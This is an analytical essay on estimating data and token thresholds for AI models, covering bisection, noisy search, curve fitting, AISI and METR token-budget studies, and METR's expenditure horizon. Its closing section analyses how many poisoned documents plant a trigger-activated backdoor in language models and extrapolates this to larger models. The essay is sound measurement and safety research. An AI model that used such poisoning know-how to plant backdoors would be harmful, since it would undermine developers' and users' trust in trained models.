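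Each run lasts at most 250,000 optimisation steps of 64 examples, which gives the limit of 16 million examples. A size passes as soon as one run succeeds, so only a failed size uses all 15 runs. The study still took over 200,000 training runs, because the main table alone covers 972 combinations of network, task and training format.

Step 3 uses the ordinary average as the midpoint, not the middle on a logarithmic scale. If the test succeeds with 16 million examples and fails with 16,000, the next test uses about 8 million. Locating a threshold of 20,000 to within 10% then takes 13 halvings, while a threshold of 10 million takes four. With logarithmic midpoints, either would take seven.

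Ebrahimi and colleagues describe N\* as the size needed to learn a task reliably, but their rule requires only one success in 15 runs, so N\* is closer to the size at which success becomes possible. The table gives some of the thresholds for a transformer and for an LSTM, a standard recurrent network that reads its input one item at a time and has a fixed-size memory. "Totals afterwards" means the network learns to write all the running totals after reading the list, and "totals alongside" means it learns to write one after each number.

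| Network and training format | 2 states, up to 5 numbers | 2 states, up to 20 numbers | 5 states, up to 5 numbers | 5 states, up to 20 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, final answer only | 37 | More than 2.1 million | 2,600 | More than 16 million |
| Transformer, totals afterwards | 36 | 744 | 148 | 1,700 |
| Transformer, totals alongside | 27 | 2,000 | 671 | 2 million |
| LSTM, final answer only | 16 | 64 | 387 | More than 16 million |
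| LSTM, totals afterwards | 45 | 13,400 | 2,000 | 68,100 |
| LSTM, totals alongside | 4 | 2 | 153 | 80 |

Neither network is better in every format. With totals alongside and five states, making the lists up to four times as long raises the transformer's threshold about 3,000-fold but roughly halves the LSTM's. Adding states also raises the transformer's threshold more. For lists of up to five numbers, going from 5 states to 100 raises the LSTM's threshold from 153 to 13,300 and the transformer's from 671 to 8 million. With totals afterwards, the transformer's best format, its threshold rises only from 148 to 5,800.

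Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute the difference to how the networks reuse what they learn. A recurrent network can apply one rule for updating the total at every position, so longer lists give it more practice at that rule. The transformer seems to learn each length separately. To check this, they added up the thresholds of separate models, each trained on one length, and divided the sum by the threshold of one model trained on all the lengths. For transformers with totals afterwards and five states, the ratio was 0.28, so the single model needed about 3.6 times as many examples as the separate models combined.

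The original table shows a dash where the table above has "more than". A dash marks a censored threshold, one known only to exceed the largest training set available, and that size varies. When transformers learned from final answers only, on lists of up to five numbers, the original table gives a dash for three states and 2,600 for five. Only 360 such lists exist with three states, which leaves 288 for training after a fifth are set aside for validation. With five states, 3,120 remain, and the transformer needed 83% of them. The dash therefore means "more than 288", which is compatible with a threshold far below 2,600, so it doesn't show that three states are harder than five.

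Some dashes also result from the strict pass mark. Dense-SSM, a second recurrent network, has a dash for the setting with 20 states, evenly mixed lengths of up to 10 numbers, and final answers only. Yet after training on the largest set, its accuracy on lists twice the maximum length rounded to 1.00.

### When success disappears at larger budgets

Bisection assumes that if one budget succeeds, every larger budget does too. The assumption can fail when the experimenter varies the amount of data but fixes the length of training, because more examples then mean fewer repetitions of each. In the state-tracking study, a full-length run on 1,000 examples uses each one 16,000 times, while a run on 16 million uses each once.

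Charton and Kempe (2024), in *Emergent properties with repeated examples*, trained transformers to multiply two numbers modulo 67. Every model trained on 600 million examples in total, but the number of distinct examples varied:

| Distinct examples | Models that reached 99% accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0 of 5 |
| 25 million | 6 of 25 |
| 50 million | 7 of 25 |
| 100 million | 0 of 30 |
| Unlimited | 0 of 30 |

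A search that started at the largest budget would have classed the task as not learned, although models sometimes learned it with 25 million examples. The failures at 100 million were at least partly due to too little training, because 5 of 19 models succeeded when Charton and Kempe extended training to 2 billion examples. The lower end of the bracket is also uncertain. If the true success rate at 10 million were 24%, as it was at 25 million, all five models would still fail about a quarter of the time.

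Language models can show the same reversal. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) trained Olmo3-7B on different numbers of worked solutions, always with 51,200 updates. Its average accuracy on three tests was 17% with 51,200 solutions used once, 28% with 12,800 used four times, and 37% with 6,400 used eight times. Every size they tried from 400 to 6,400 solutions reached a 30% target, and no larger size did.

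In *Less Data, Faster Training* (2026), Liu, Goel and colleagues found that smaller datasets sped up learning across several tasks, network types and training algorithms. They attribute this to chance imbalances in small samples, which help the network learn by making some layers grow faster relative to others. Adjusting the layers' starting values or learning rates by hand substantially reduced the advantage of small datasets. If a network succeeds with a small dataset but fails with a larger one, the training recipe may therefore be at fault rather than the data.

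Even a flat curve is hard to interpret if the length of training is fixed. Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, trained four control programs to make a robot arm put a ball in a basket, using between 12 and 200 human demonstrations. ACT rose from 1 success in 40 attempts with 12 demonstrations to 37 in 40 with 100. π0.5 reached 28 in 40 with 25 demonstrations and then stayed near 70%. It did not reach 80% at any budget tested, so its threshold for that success rate is censored. Cowling could not tell whether 70% was its ceiling because, with training length fixed, a program trained on 200 demonstrations saw each one about one-seventeenth as often as a program trained on 12.

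A few tests well above the supposed threshold would expose most such reversals. The experimenter can also lengthen training as the dataset grows, but the experiment then instead measures how much data is enough when training time is not the constraint.

### When a test gives the wrong answer

Near the threshold, a test's result depends partly on luck. The hypothetical agent from the previous section, whose odds of success are the square of its budget in millions of tokens, succeeds half the time at 1 million. An experimenter who tests each budget once to find that point will be wrong 1% of the time at 10 million tokens, 20% at 2 million and 45% at 1.1 million. A mistake at 1.1 million matters little because that budget is within 10% of the right answer, but a mistake far from the threshold does much more harm because bisection discards the half of the bracket that contains the threshold and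 never returns to it.

If each of seven tests has a 20% chance of error, the chance of making no error is 0.8⁷, or 21%. Suppose the search covers 1,000 to 16 million examples, the true threshold is 20,000, and the first test, at 126,000, fails by chance. All the remaining tests then use larger sizes, and if they all pass, the search gives a threshold between 126,000 and 136,000, more than six times too high. A long run of identical results that pushes the search against one end of the bracket is a warning sign. Retesting both ends before reporting a result would catch many such errors.

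Measuring a trained model also adds noise. When Cowling tested the same robot program twice, with ten attempts each time, the results differed by 2 successes on average. With a pass mark of 7 out of 10, a program with a true success rate of 50% would pass 17% of the time, and one with a rate of 70% would fail 35% of the time.

A simple remedy is to test each budget several times and go by the majority. If each test is wrong 20% of the time, the results over seven budgets are:

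| Tests per budget | Chance that the majority is wrong | Chance of no error in the search | Total tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 21% | 7 |
| 3 | 10% | 46% | 21 |
| 5 | 6% | 66% | 35 |
| 9 | 2% | 87% | 63 |

Close to the threshold, voting helps much less. At 1.1 million tokens, a majority of nine runs is still wrong about 38% of the time. Gretta and Price (2023), in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, therefore accept any budget at which the success rate is within a margin ε of the target. The number of tests grows roughly with 1/ε², so halving the margin requires about four times as many tests.

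The number of runs needed depends heavily on how steeply the success rate rises at the threshold. Gretta and Price prove a lower limit on the average number of runs that any method needs. For 100 candidate sizes and a 90% chance of a correct result, the limit is about 170 runs if sizes below the threshold succeed 40% of the time and sizes above it succeed 60% of the time. If the rates are 10% and 90%, the limit is about 10 runs.

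### Searches that can correct themselves

Probabilistic bisection never rules out a budget entirely. *Probabilistic Bisection with Spatial Metamodels* (2018) explains that the method treats the unknown threshold as a random quantity and updates its probability distribution after each noisy answer. The experimenter tests the median of that distribution, the budget with half the probability on each side. If answers are right 80% of the time, each answer multiplies the probability on the side it favours by 1.6 and the probability on the other side by 0.4.

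In the example with the false failure at 126,000, the sizes above that point now have 80% of the probability and those below have 20%. The new median is about 777,000, whereas ordinary bisection would have tested 1.4 million next. A pass at 777,000 moves the median to about 250,000, and a pass there moves it to about 113,000, so two correct results bring the search back below 126,000.

The multipliers depend on the error rate, which the basic method assumes is constant. In practice, the rate rises towards 50% near the threshold. In *Probabilistic bisection converges almost as quickly as stochastic approximation*, Frazier, Henderson and Waeber (2016) analyse a version that handles this by repeating the test at each point until the direction is statistically clear. They see the final distribution as an advantage of the method because it gives insight into where the answer lies as well as a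 single estimate.

The extra complexity may not be worthwhile in a small search. Gretta and Price's own Bayesian algorithm, which adds further stages to this procedure, needed 2.3 times fewer tests than voting when there were a billion candidate budgets. But it needed fewer tests only when there were more than about 1,000 candidates, and a search to within 10% over the range above has about 100 candidates.

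Psychophysicists, who measure things like the faintest sound a person can hear, use staircase methods that also work for budgets. In the basic version, the experimenter lowers the budget by a fixed factor after each success and raises it by the same factor after each failure. The budget soon moves up and down around the point where the agent succeeds half the time. The experimenter estimates that point by averaging the budgets at which the staircase changed direction, leaving out the first few. To find the budget for a higher success rate, the experimenter lowers the budget only after three successes in a row and raises it after any failure. The staircase then settles where the chance of three successes in a row is one half, which corresponds to a success rate of about 79%. The invented agent reaches that rate at about 2 million tokens.

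A staircase recovers from an unlucky result within a few steps and requires no assumption about the error rate. But each budget depends on the previous result, so the tests cannot run at the same time. This hardly matters in a hearing test, where the listener hears a tone every few seconds, but a staircase of 40 training runs that each last a day takes 40 days.

### Estimating the curve instead of the crossing

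A grid avoids the wait, because all its runs can start together. Toxicologists work this way when they give groups of animals different doses and estimate the LD50, the dose that kills half of them. They fit an S-shaped curve, often a logistic one, to the share that died at each dose. For AI budgets the curve is

p(x) = 1 / (1 + (x₅₀ / x)ᵏ)

where x₅₀ is the budget with a 50% success rate and k is the steepness. The experimenter runs several seeds at each of perhaps six or eight budgets, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, and a program finds the values of x₅₀ and k that make the observed successes and failures most probable. Every run contributes to the estimate, so one unlucky result shifts it only slightly. The invented agent follows this curve exactly, with x₅₀ at 1 million tokens and k equal to 2.

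The fitted curve also gives other thresholds. The 90% threshold is x₅₀ × 9^(1/k), or 3 million tokens for the invented agent, and the 99% threshold is x₅₀ × 99^(1/k), or 10 million. Strict thresholds are much more sensitive to errors in k. If the fit gives k = 1.5 instead of 2, the 50% threshold stays the same, but the 90% threshold rises to 4.3 million and the 99% threshold to 21 million. Runs near the 50% point are therefore weak evidence of where the 99% threshold lies. The formula needs changing if success doesn't start at zero, as on a four-option test where guessing scores 25%, and no S-shaped curve fits results that rise and then fall, like those for modular multiplication. Fitting a curve also takes more than a few budgets. One study of poisoned training data tried only three amounts, which can at most bracket the threshold.

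A Gaussian process is a more flexible way to fit a curve. It assumes only that performance changes smoothly with the budget, and it gives an estimate with a margin of uncertainty at every point. Olaniran, Shamsutdinova and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Gaussian Process Search for Simulation-Based Sample Size Estimation*, compared this approach with bisection in pmsims, a software package that estimates how many patients' records researchers need to build a medical prediction model. Its Gaussian-process search has four stages:

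1. Double or halve a starting size until the results lie on both sides of the target.
2. Simulate datasets of a few sizes within that bracket, fit a prediction model to each, and fit a Gaussian process to the scores.
3. Use the fitted curve to choose the next size, run 20 simulations there, and update the curve.
4. Repeat until the simulations run out, then report the smallest size at which the estimated score meets the target.

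The researchers ran each search 100 times with 1,000 simulations. In one case with 100 input variables and a strong signal, bisection averaged 710 patients and the Gaussian process 707, but the standard deviation was 6.3% of the average for bisection and 0.6% for the Gaussian process. In a harder case with a rare outcome and a stricter criterion, bisection averaged 3,778 patients with a standard deviation of 36%, and the Gaussian process averaged 3,515 with a standard deviation of 28%. The Gaussian process had the best average rank for consistency in 11 of 12 groups of tests, and bisection came last or tied for last in all 12. A hybrid that began with bisection usually ranked between the two.

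The Gaussian process has an advantage because it combines the scores from all sizes, whereas bisection reduces each score to a pass or a fail. But the comparison may exaggerate this advantage, because bisection used only 220 of the 1,000 simulations to narrow a bracket of 2,000 patients to a single patient in 11 halvings. Dividing all 1,000 simulations among those 11 sizes would roughly halve the noise in each average score.

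It is also unclear how well the result carries over to neural networks. Simulating a thousand small regressions takes little compute, but a thousand training runs for one threshold would take far more than most experimenters have. A success rate that jumps abruptly also violates the smoothness assumption. Olaniran and colleagues warn that early estimates may be unstable if the curve is flat or has several peaks, and that the first stage may miss the target if performance falls as the sample grows.

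### One long run or many separate runs

A single long training run seems to show how the score changes across a whole range of budgets. The experimenter saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, during the run and notes when the score first reaches the target. Kopiczko and colleagues instead trained a separate model, with its own learning-rate schedule, for every combination of dataset size and number of repetitions.

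The learning-rate schedule is a good reason to train a separate model for each budget rather than test checkpoints from one long run. Many developers lower the learning rate gradually to almost zero by the end of training, and a model usually improves noticeably as the rate falls. On the common cosine schedule, the rate is still about 85% of its peak a quarter of the way through. A checkpoint from that point will usually score worse than a model whose schedule was planned for a quarter of the budget, so using checkpoints from a long run tends to overstate the threshold.

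Taking the first checkpoint that passes as the threshold can make the estimate too low, because a model may pass by chance. If a model below the threshold has an independent 5% chance of passing at each of 20 checkpoints, it passes at least once 64% of the time. The experimenter can guard against this by requiring the next few checkpoints to pass as well, or by retesting the first passing checkpoint on new questions. The learning-rate schedule can make the estimate too high, because checkpoints partway through a long run are tested before the rate has finished falling. To avoid this with less compute than separate full runs, the experimenter can keep the learning rate constant in the long run and start a short branch for each budget of interest, in which the rate falls to zero. The steps in the branch count towards the budget.

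## How many tokens do AI agents need before they succeed at a task?

The number of tokens a model needs ranges from a few hundred to tens of millions or more. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) looks for the smallest budget at which a reasoning model keeps at least 95% of its uncapped accuracy, at that budget and at every larger one. On GSM8K and MATH-500, two sets of fairly routine mathematics problems, 256 tokens of reasoning were enough. This was the smallest budget tested, so the true threshold may be lower. No budget met the standard on the AIME competition problems, because some runs never settled on an answer and accuracy never stabilised. No model finished "The Last Ones", the simulated 20-hour attack, with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI also cites MirrorCode, a test by the research group Epoch in which models rebuild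 existing programs from scratch, where one recent model used up to 1 billion tokens to make progress that earlier models could not.

A token threshold is easier to find than a training-data threshold. The experimenter can let a trained model work up to a high token cap and record when each run first succeeds, so the same runs also give results for every smaller budget.

### Raising the cap on seven benchmarks

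McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, did this at AISI with 12 models and seven benchmarks, though not every model took every benchmark. The main experiment tested three generations of models from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026. Its five benchmarks were TerminalBench (command-line tasks), SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering), FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics), Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many disciplines) and HealthBench. The researchers added earlier AISI results from "The Last Ones" and from 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which an agent must break into a system to find hidden text.

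In the main experiment, each model attempted each task five times with feedback on whether its answers were correct and five times without. The cyber runs all had feedback. Token caps ranged from 5 million per run on Humanity's Last Exam to 100 million on "The Last Ones". When a run's text grew beyond about 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the older part with a summary, a technique called context compaction. Models could submit up to 999 answers per run.

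For each successful run, the researchers recorded how many tokens the model had used when it first submitted a correct answer. This number is the run's threshold. The score at budget x is the share of all runs that had succeeded within x tokens. The table compares scores at the largest budget in common use with scores at the study's cap, and the last column shows the average gain per tenfold increase in budget.

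| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Cap in the study | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

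HealthBench and TerminalBench scores each rose by about a point or less, but the HealthBench budget grew 625-fold while the TerminalBench budget grew by only 37%, so the TerminalBench gain was large for the size of the increase. The usual token budget for TerminalBench is hard to determine because its published tests limit time instead of tokens. McFadyen and colleagues estimate that these time limits correspond to between 932,000 and 7.3 million tokens, and they measured the gain from the top of that range. AISI measured from 1 million to 10 million tokens and found an improvement of about 25% on the two software benchmarks.

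McFadyen and colleagues checked whether each curve was still rising at the cap by looking at the last doubling of the budget, and counted it as flat if it was climbing by less than 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens. By this rule, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench, and all ten that took the capture-the-flag tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. On "The Last Ones", three of five models were still improving. The other two were the oldest, Sonnet 4.5, which apparently got stuck early, and the newest, Mythos Preview, which levelled off at a high score. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models flattened early, while later ones generally kept climbing.

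The rule is lenient for a small benchmark. The FrontierMath set has only 12 tasks, so each model made 120 runs. A single success in the second half of the budget adds 0.8 points over one doubling, or 2.8 points per tenfold increase, which is enough for the curve to count as rising. The small sample also makes the average gain on FrontierMath uncertain.

A flat curve may also understate the benefit of a larger budget, because many runs ended before the cap. To save tokens, a program stopped a run when another model judged that three or more submissions in a row gave the same answer. In the runs without feedback, this happened in 94% of cases on FrontierMath, 98% on Humanity's Last Exam and 100% on HealthBench, compared with 66% on TerminalBench. The curve counts an unsuccessful run that stopped early as a failure at every larger budget, although a different prompt or a fresh start might have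 made use of the remaining tokens.

More tokens can help an unfinished run but not one that has already stopped with a wrong answer, so *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) treats a right answer, a wrong answer and running out of tokens as three competing outcomes. With a cap of 128 tokens, the models in its data answered 0.14% of questions correctly on a single try. A method that ignored the cap predicted 15.8%, while the paper's method predicted 1.1%.

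### How the run is organised

Feedback can lower a threshold without any change to the model. On Humanity's Last Exam, allowing further submissions raised success by 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was correct, and by 9 points when it was not. Agents that write code or attack computers often get such feedback from the task itself, but a person with an unsolved research question cannot tell the agent whether its answer is correct. Even in runs without feedback, McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any of its submissions was correct. When they counted only the first or the last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks.

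A fixed token budget can be used for one long run or split across several short ones. At the token cap on Humanity's Last Exam, the chance of at least one success was 42% with one long run and 61% with ten runs of a tenth the length. On FrontierMath, splitting the budget the same way raised it only from 63% to 65%. Short runs help only when each is long enough to make progress on the task. Ten short runs overtook one long run at a total of about 219,000 tokens on Humanity's Last Exam, but only at 5 to 10 million on TerminalBench. The newest models gained least from splitting the budget. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did better on FrontierMath with one long run, even at the cap.

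### Reach, reliability and efficiency

McFadyen and colleagues separately measured three ways a newer model can improve on an older one. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two runs, a rule meant to exclude lucky successes. Reliability is the share of runs that succeed on the tasks within reach. Efficiency is the number of output tokens that a successful run needs on those tasks.

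The table shows the change from the oldest model to the newest on a task of average difficulty, calculated from their regression estimates. The token column covers only tasks that every model could solve, because newer models also solve harder tasks, which may take more tokens.

| Benchmark | Reach (points) | Reliability (points) | Output tokens per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag tasks | +49 | +22 | −60% |
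| TerminalBench | +25 | +15 | −39% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 | +10 | −22% |
| FrontierMath | +63 | +61 | Too few shared tasks |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 | +22 | No clear change |
| HealthBench | +10 | No clear change | −37% |

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that progress came mainly from reach and reliability. Token savings were still considerable on some benchmarks, including 60% in a year on the cyber tasks. But only 27 of the 71 cyber tasks were within every model's reach. On the other 44, at least one model has no reliable threshold to compare, so the fall in thresholds on tasks every model could do leaves out much of the progress. The averages also hide the tasks on which newer models did worse than their predecessors, which AISI put at roughly 10 to 30%, depending on the benchmark.

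Better reliability lowers a threshold if the experimenter counts the tokens used in failed runs. Suppose a successful run takes 5 million tokens and a failed one uses its full allowance of 50 million. A model that succeeds 40% of the time needs an average of 80 million tokens per success, by the formula for average running time. At an 80% success rate, it needs 17.5 million. The threshold falls by a factor of more than four, although successful runs still take 5 million tokens.

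Whether a gain counts as reach or efficiency depends on the cap. If an old model would solve a task with 80 million tokens and a new one solves it with 30 million, the new model is more efficient. But under a cap of 50 million, the old model always fails, so the gain is counted as reach. This could have happened on the capture-the-flag tasks, where every model was still improving at the cap. On FrontierMath the oldest models had levelled off, which makes a true gain in reach more likely.

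AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) tests models on Zero Energy, a simulated network with stronger security than "The Last Ones" and no deliberately planted way in. The two Astra models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, solved it in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, so its threshold, if it has one, is above the budget tested.

McFadyen and colleagues also measured the onset of success on each benchmark, which they define as the budget at which a model's success rate first exceeds 5%. Newer models tended to reach it with fewer tokens, but the trend was weak. The strongest correlation with release date was −0.47, on a scale where −1 would mean that each new model needed fewer tokens than all the earlier ones. With six models, chance alone would produce a correlation of −0.47 or lower about 14% of the time. Scores at the cap followed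 release dates much more closely, with correlations of 0.73 or more on four of the six benchmarks. One reason may be that a model can pass 5% by solving only the few easiest tasks, which old models may solve with almost as few tokens as new ones. A 50% threshold would depend on harder tasks, but some models would never reach it.

### Minimum tokens and human working time

Some tasks need far more tokens than others on the same benchmark. AISI found that models solved about 8% of its narrow cyber tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more, and a few took up to 50 million. To find out what sets the requirement, AISI plotted the fewest tokens with which any model had solved each task against the time that a skilled human would take. This threshold scaling curve covers 289 tasks:

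- 211 are software engineering tasks from METR, which 20 models released between March 2023 and December 2025 attempted.
- 78 are AISI's cyber tasks, which 11 models released between April 2025 and April 2026 attempted.

In both groups the minimum roughly follows a power law:

minimum tokens ≈ c × (human time)ᵇ, with b between about 0.7 and 1.0

If b is 1, a task that takes a person twice as long needs twice as many tokens. If b is 0.7, it needs 62% more. A fixed token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which can distort estimates of how fast models are improving.

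AISI illustrates the law with a minute-long task that takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long one that takes millions and a week-long one that takes billions. These figures rise faster than the fitted exponent implies. An exponent of 1 gives a 60-fold increase from a minute to an hour, but going from thousands to millions is at least a 100-fold increase. Either the examples are imprecise or the trend steepens for longer tasks. AISI also warns that individual tasks vary widely around the trend, and that it has tested the relationship only in these two fields.

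The relationship is easy to confuse with the benefit of extra thinking. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that a person also takes twice as long to do twice as much work, without becoming more skilled. Inference scaling in the narrower sense means that extra tokens help a model succeed at a task it would otherwise fail. Redwood Research expects a model's costs to rise in proportion to task length at first, and each further gain beyond some length to require more and more computation. The proportional part would produce an exponent near 1.

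AISI found the pattern even though it used only the success with the fewest tokens for each task, and it takes this as a sign that the work itself requires a minimum number of tokens. But the lowest count falls as the experimenter adds runs. Suppose the tokens used by successful runs follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of a factor of two. The lowest count among five successes is then about 45% of the typical count, and the lowest among 50 is about 21%. Neither figure is the minimum the work requires, because a few hundred more runs would find a success that used even fewer tokens.

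Easy tasks have many more successes than hard ones, so this error makes the line steeper. With equal numbers of successes, it would only shift the line down. If one-minute tasks had 50 successes each and ten-hour tasks had one, the short tasks would appear to need nearly five times fewer tokens than they should, relative to the long ones. Over that range, the error would add about 0.24 to the exponent, turning a true value of 0.7 into 0.94.

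Unsolved tasks have the opposite effect and make the slope too shallow. A long task that needs more tokens than the cap doesn't appear on the chart, so the long tasks that do appear are the ones that needed unusually few tokens. The hardest tasks may also have been solved only by the newest models, which are often more efficient, and this too would flatten the line. The size of these errors depends on how many runs and failures are behind each point, and without those numbers nobody can tell whether the true exponent is above or below the fitted one.

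Using the median token count avoids most of these problems. If a model attempts each task five times and the experimenter ranks every failure as using more tokens than any success, the third-lowest run estimates the budget at which half of runs succeed. Adding runs makes this estimate more precise without steadily lowering it. When three or more runs fail, the median is censored at the cap, and the task stays in the analysis as "more than 50 million tokens" instead of being dropped.

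AISI promised a paper that would break its curves down by task, and Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues now provide such an analysis in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*. Across a whole benchmark, the success rate rises linearly with the logarithm of the token budget. On a single task, they find that the number of tokens to success varies little between runs on a logarithmic scale, so the success rate follows a fairly steep S-shaped curve. The benchmark's straight line is consistent with an average of many such curves, each rising at a different budget.

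This makes one long run different from a series of independent tries. If every try has the same small chance of success, the slowest tenth of such series need at least 22 times as many tokens to reach a first success as the fastest tenth. Work that consists of many sequential steps is more predictable, because quick steps and slow ones average out. With 32 steps of equal average length, each as variable as such a series, the same ratio is only about 1.6. The threshold for this kind of task is therefore much sharper, and stopping slightly too early can reduce the chance of success from nearly 100% to nearly zero.

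The analysis by task also suggests a way to save money, because Jorgensen and colleagues could tell successive generations of models apart from just 20 runs, each cut off at 1 million tokens. The full evaluation takes five runs on each of 107 tasks, with 50 million tokens per run. However, they found it hard to predict which new tasks a new model would solve, so small runs can show only that a model is better than its predecessor. AISI is working to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a model's reach has stopped growing as its budget rises.

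### When humans become the better buy

METR's expenditure horizon is the largest budget at which an agent does at least as well as humans who spend the same amount. A capable agent has a high expenditure horizon and a low token threshold.

For its first estimates, METR had six models try to speed up the NanoGPT speedrun, each in a single run that could cost up to $10,000 over five days. They started from a record of 85.56 seconds set in March 2026. METR rounded its estimate of the human cost to $2,500 for each 1% of further speedup, so the human line is

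human speedup in % = dollars spent / 2,500

Opus 4.8's curve met this line at $3,300, a budget at which humans and the agent would each gain about 1.3%. GPT-5.5's curve met it at $2,300. The estimates for all six models range from $0 to $3,300, far below the roughly $250,000 that METR estimates humans have spent on the contest.

The two zeros belong to GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, which at first seemed to make progress. Training times vary from run to run, and each agent's curve showed its best result so far, which can only improve. METR then did at least 40 reruns of every solution with claimed progress, and these two models' gains vanished. Selecting the best of many noisy results causes the same problem as selecting the success that used the fewest tokens on a cyber task. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants. If all of them had been equally fast and it had timed each once, the best would still have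 looked about three standard deviations faster than average.

Some gains that survived the reruns were of little use. The speedrun's maintainer rejected several as brittle, including a trick that stopped training as soon as the model first reached the target. He would have accepted changes that account for about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. METR had also discarded an earlier set of runs that started from a 2024 record, because the models had apparently memorized improvements people had made since.

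The horizon depends heavily on the assumed cost of human work:

| Human cost of a 1% speedup | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

At $1,000 the two models swap ranks. METR thinks its estimate of human effort is probably too low, partly because it leaves out background work, such as the 500 or so hours of thinking and discussion over a year that one contributor mentioned. A higher human cost would lengthen the horizons. The $14,400 figure is above the $10,000 limit on each run, so it is a guess about what Opus 4.8 would have done with more money. If the model would have made further progress, the crossing point is even higher. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that the tests did not include Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5, so the estimates are already dated.

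The two curves cross only if an agent's returns diminish faster than a human's. *Expenditure on Agents* (Cunningham, 2026) argues that this is broadly true of present agents, which do most tasks either more cheaply than people or not at all. METR explains this by comparing optimisation to picking apples, where an agent that can reach only certain kinds of improvement collects those quickly and leaves little for a second run to find.

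*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compares coding agents with expert contestants in AtCoder programming contests, where entrants look for the best solution they can find. It rates them on an Elo scale, based on who beats whom. Making independent attempts and keeping the best raises the rating by a fixed amount each time the number of tokens doubles. After the first few context compactions, agents improved no faster than that, so each further gain of the same size took double the tokens of the last, or some other constant multiple. The human contestants improved faster. On one packing puzzle with a total of 100 million tokens, agents scored 264 points higher with three sessions than with one long session, and 355 points higher than with ten short ones.

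## How much training data does it take to instil or restore a behaviour?

A few hundred documents can plant a behaviour in a language model, even if the model also trains on hundreds of billions of tokens of other text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how many documents it takes to plant a backdoor, which is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Researchers call these documents "poisoned" because an attacker could slip them into the public web pages that developers collect for training.

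The experimenters trained models from scratch at four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. At each size, they used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of training compute. At the two smaller sizes, they also trained models on half and double that amount. For each of these eight combinations of model size and data, they tried 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, with three random seeds for each number, for a total of 72 models.

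The planted behaviour was to write gibberish after the trigger. Souly and colleagues detected it using perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model. They had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, and counted the backdoor as present if the trigger raised the average perplexity per token by more than 50. Every model size met this criterion with 250 documents, and none met it with 100. The rise at 250 documents exceeded 200, so those models would also have passed a threshold of 200.

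The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the 600-million-parameter model's training text and 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's.

Three seeds give only weak evidence about any one model size. Three successes in three runs show only that the true success rate is above 37%, with 95% confidence, and three failures show that it is below 63%. Pooling the eight combinations gives much tighter limits, above 88% at 250 documents and below 12% at 100, but it assumes that all the models have the same success rate, which is what the experiment was meant to test.

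### What the grid implies for larger models

Taking the results at face value, the threshold is somewhere between 100 and 250 documents at every size. Suppose that it follows a power law in model size:

threshold = c × (model size)ᵇ

The exponent b is the slope of a threshold scaling curve with logarithmic axes. The steepest rise that fits the results starts just above 100 documents at 600 million parameters and ends at 250 documents at 13 billion, a size about 22 times as large. The exponent is then

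b = log(250 / 100) / log(13 / 0.6) ≈ 0.30

The steepest fall gives about −0.30. The table compares some possible growth laws with the largest increase the grid allows, 2.5-fold.

| How the threshold grows with model size | Exponent b | Increase from 600 million to 13 billion parameters | Fits the grid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0 | None | Yes |
| As the fourth root | 0.25 | 2.2-fold | Yes |
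| As the cube root | 0.33 | 2.8-fold | No, but only just |
| As the square root | 0.5 | 4.7-fold | No |
| In proportion | 1 | 22-fold | No |

The experiment therefore rules out proportional growth by a wide margin, but it doesn't show that the threshold is constant. If the power law continued to hold, a model ten times larger could need anything from half to twice as many documents, and a model with a trillion parameters could need about 27 to 910. Proportional growth to that size, starting from 250 documents at 13 billion parameters, would require 19,000.

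A finer search would make the estimate of the exponent much more precise. Four steps of bisection on a logarithmic scale would narrow a bracket of 100 to 250 until its upper end was 6% above its lower end. Doing this at the smallest and largest sizes, with three seeds per step, would take 24 training runs and fix the exponent to within about 0.02, if no test near the threshold gave a misleading result. Some tests probably would, so the search would need more than 24 runs.

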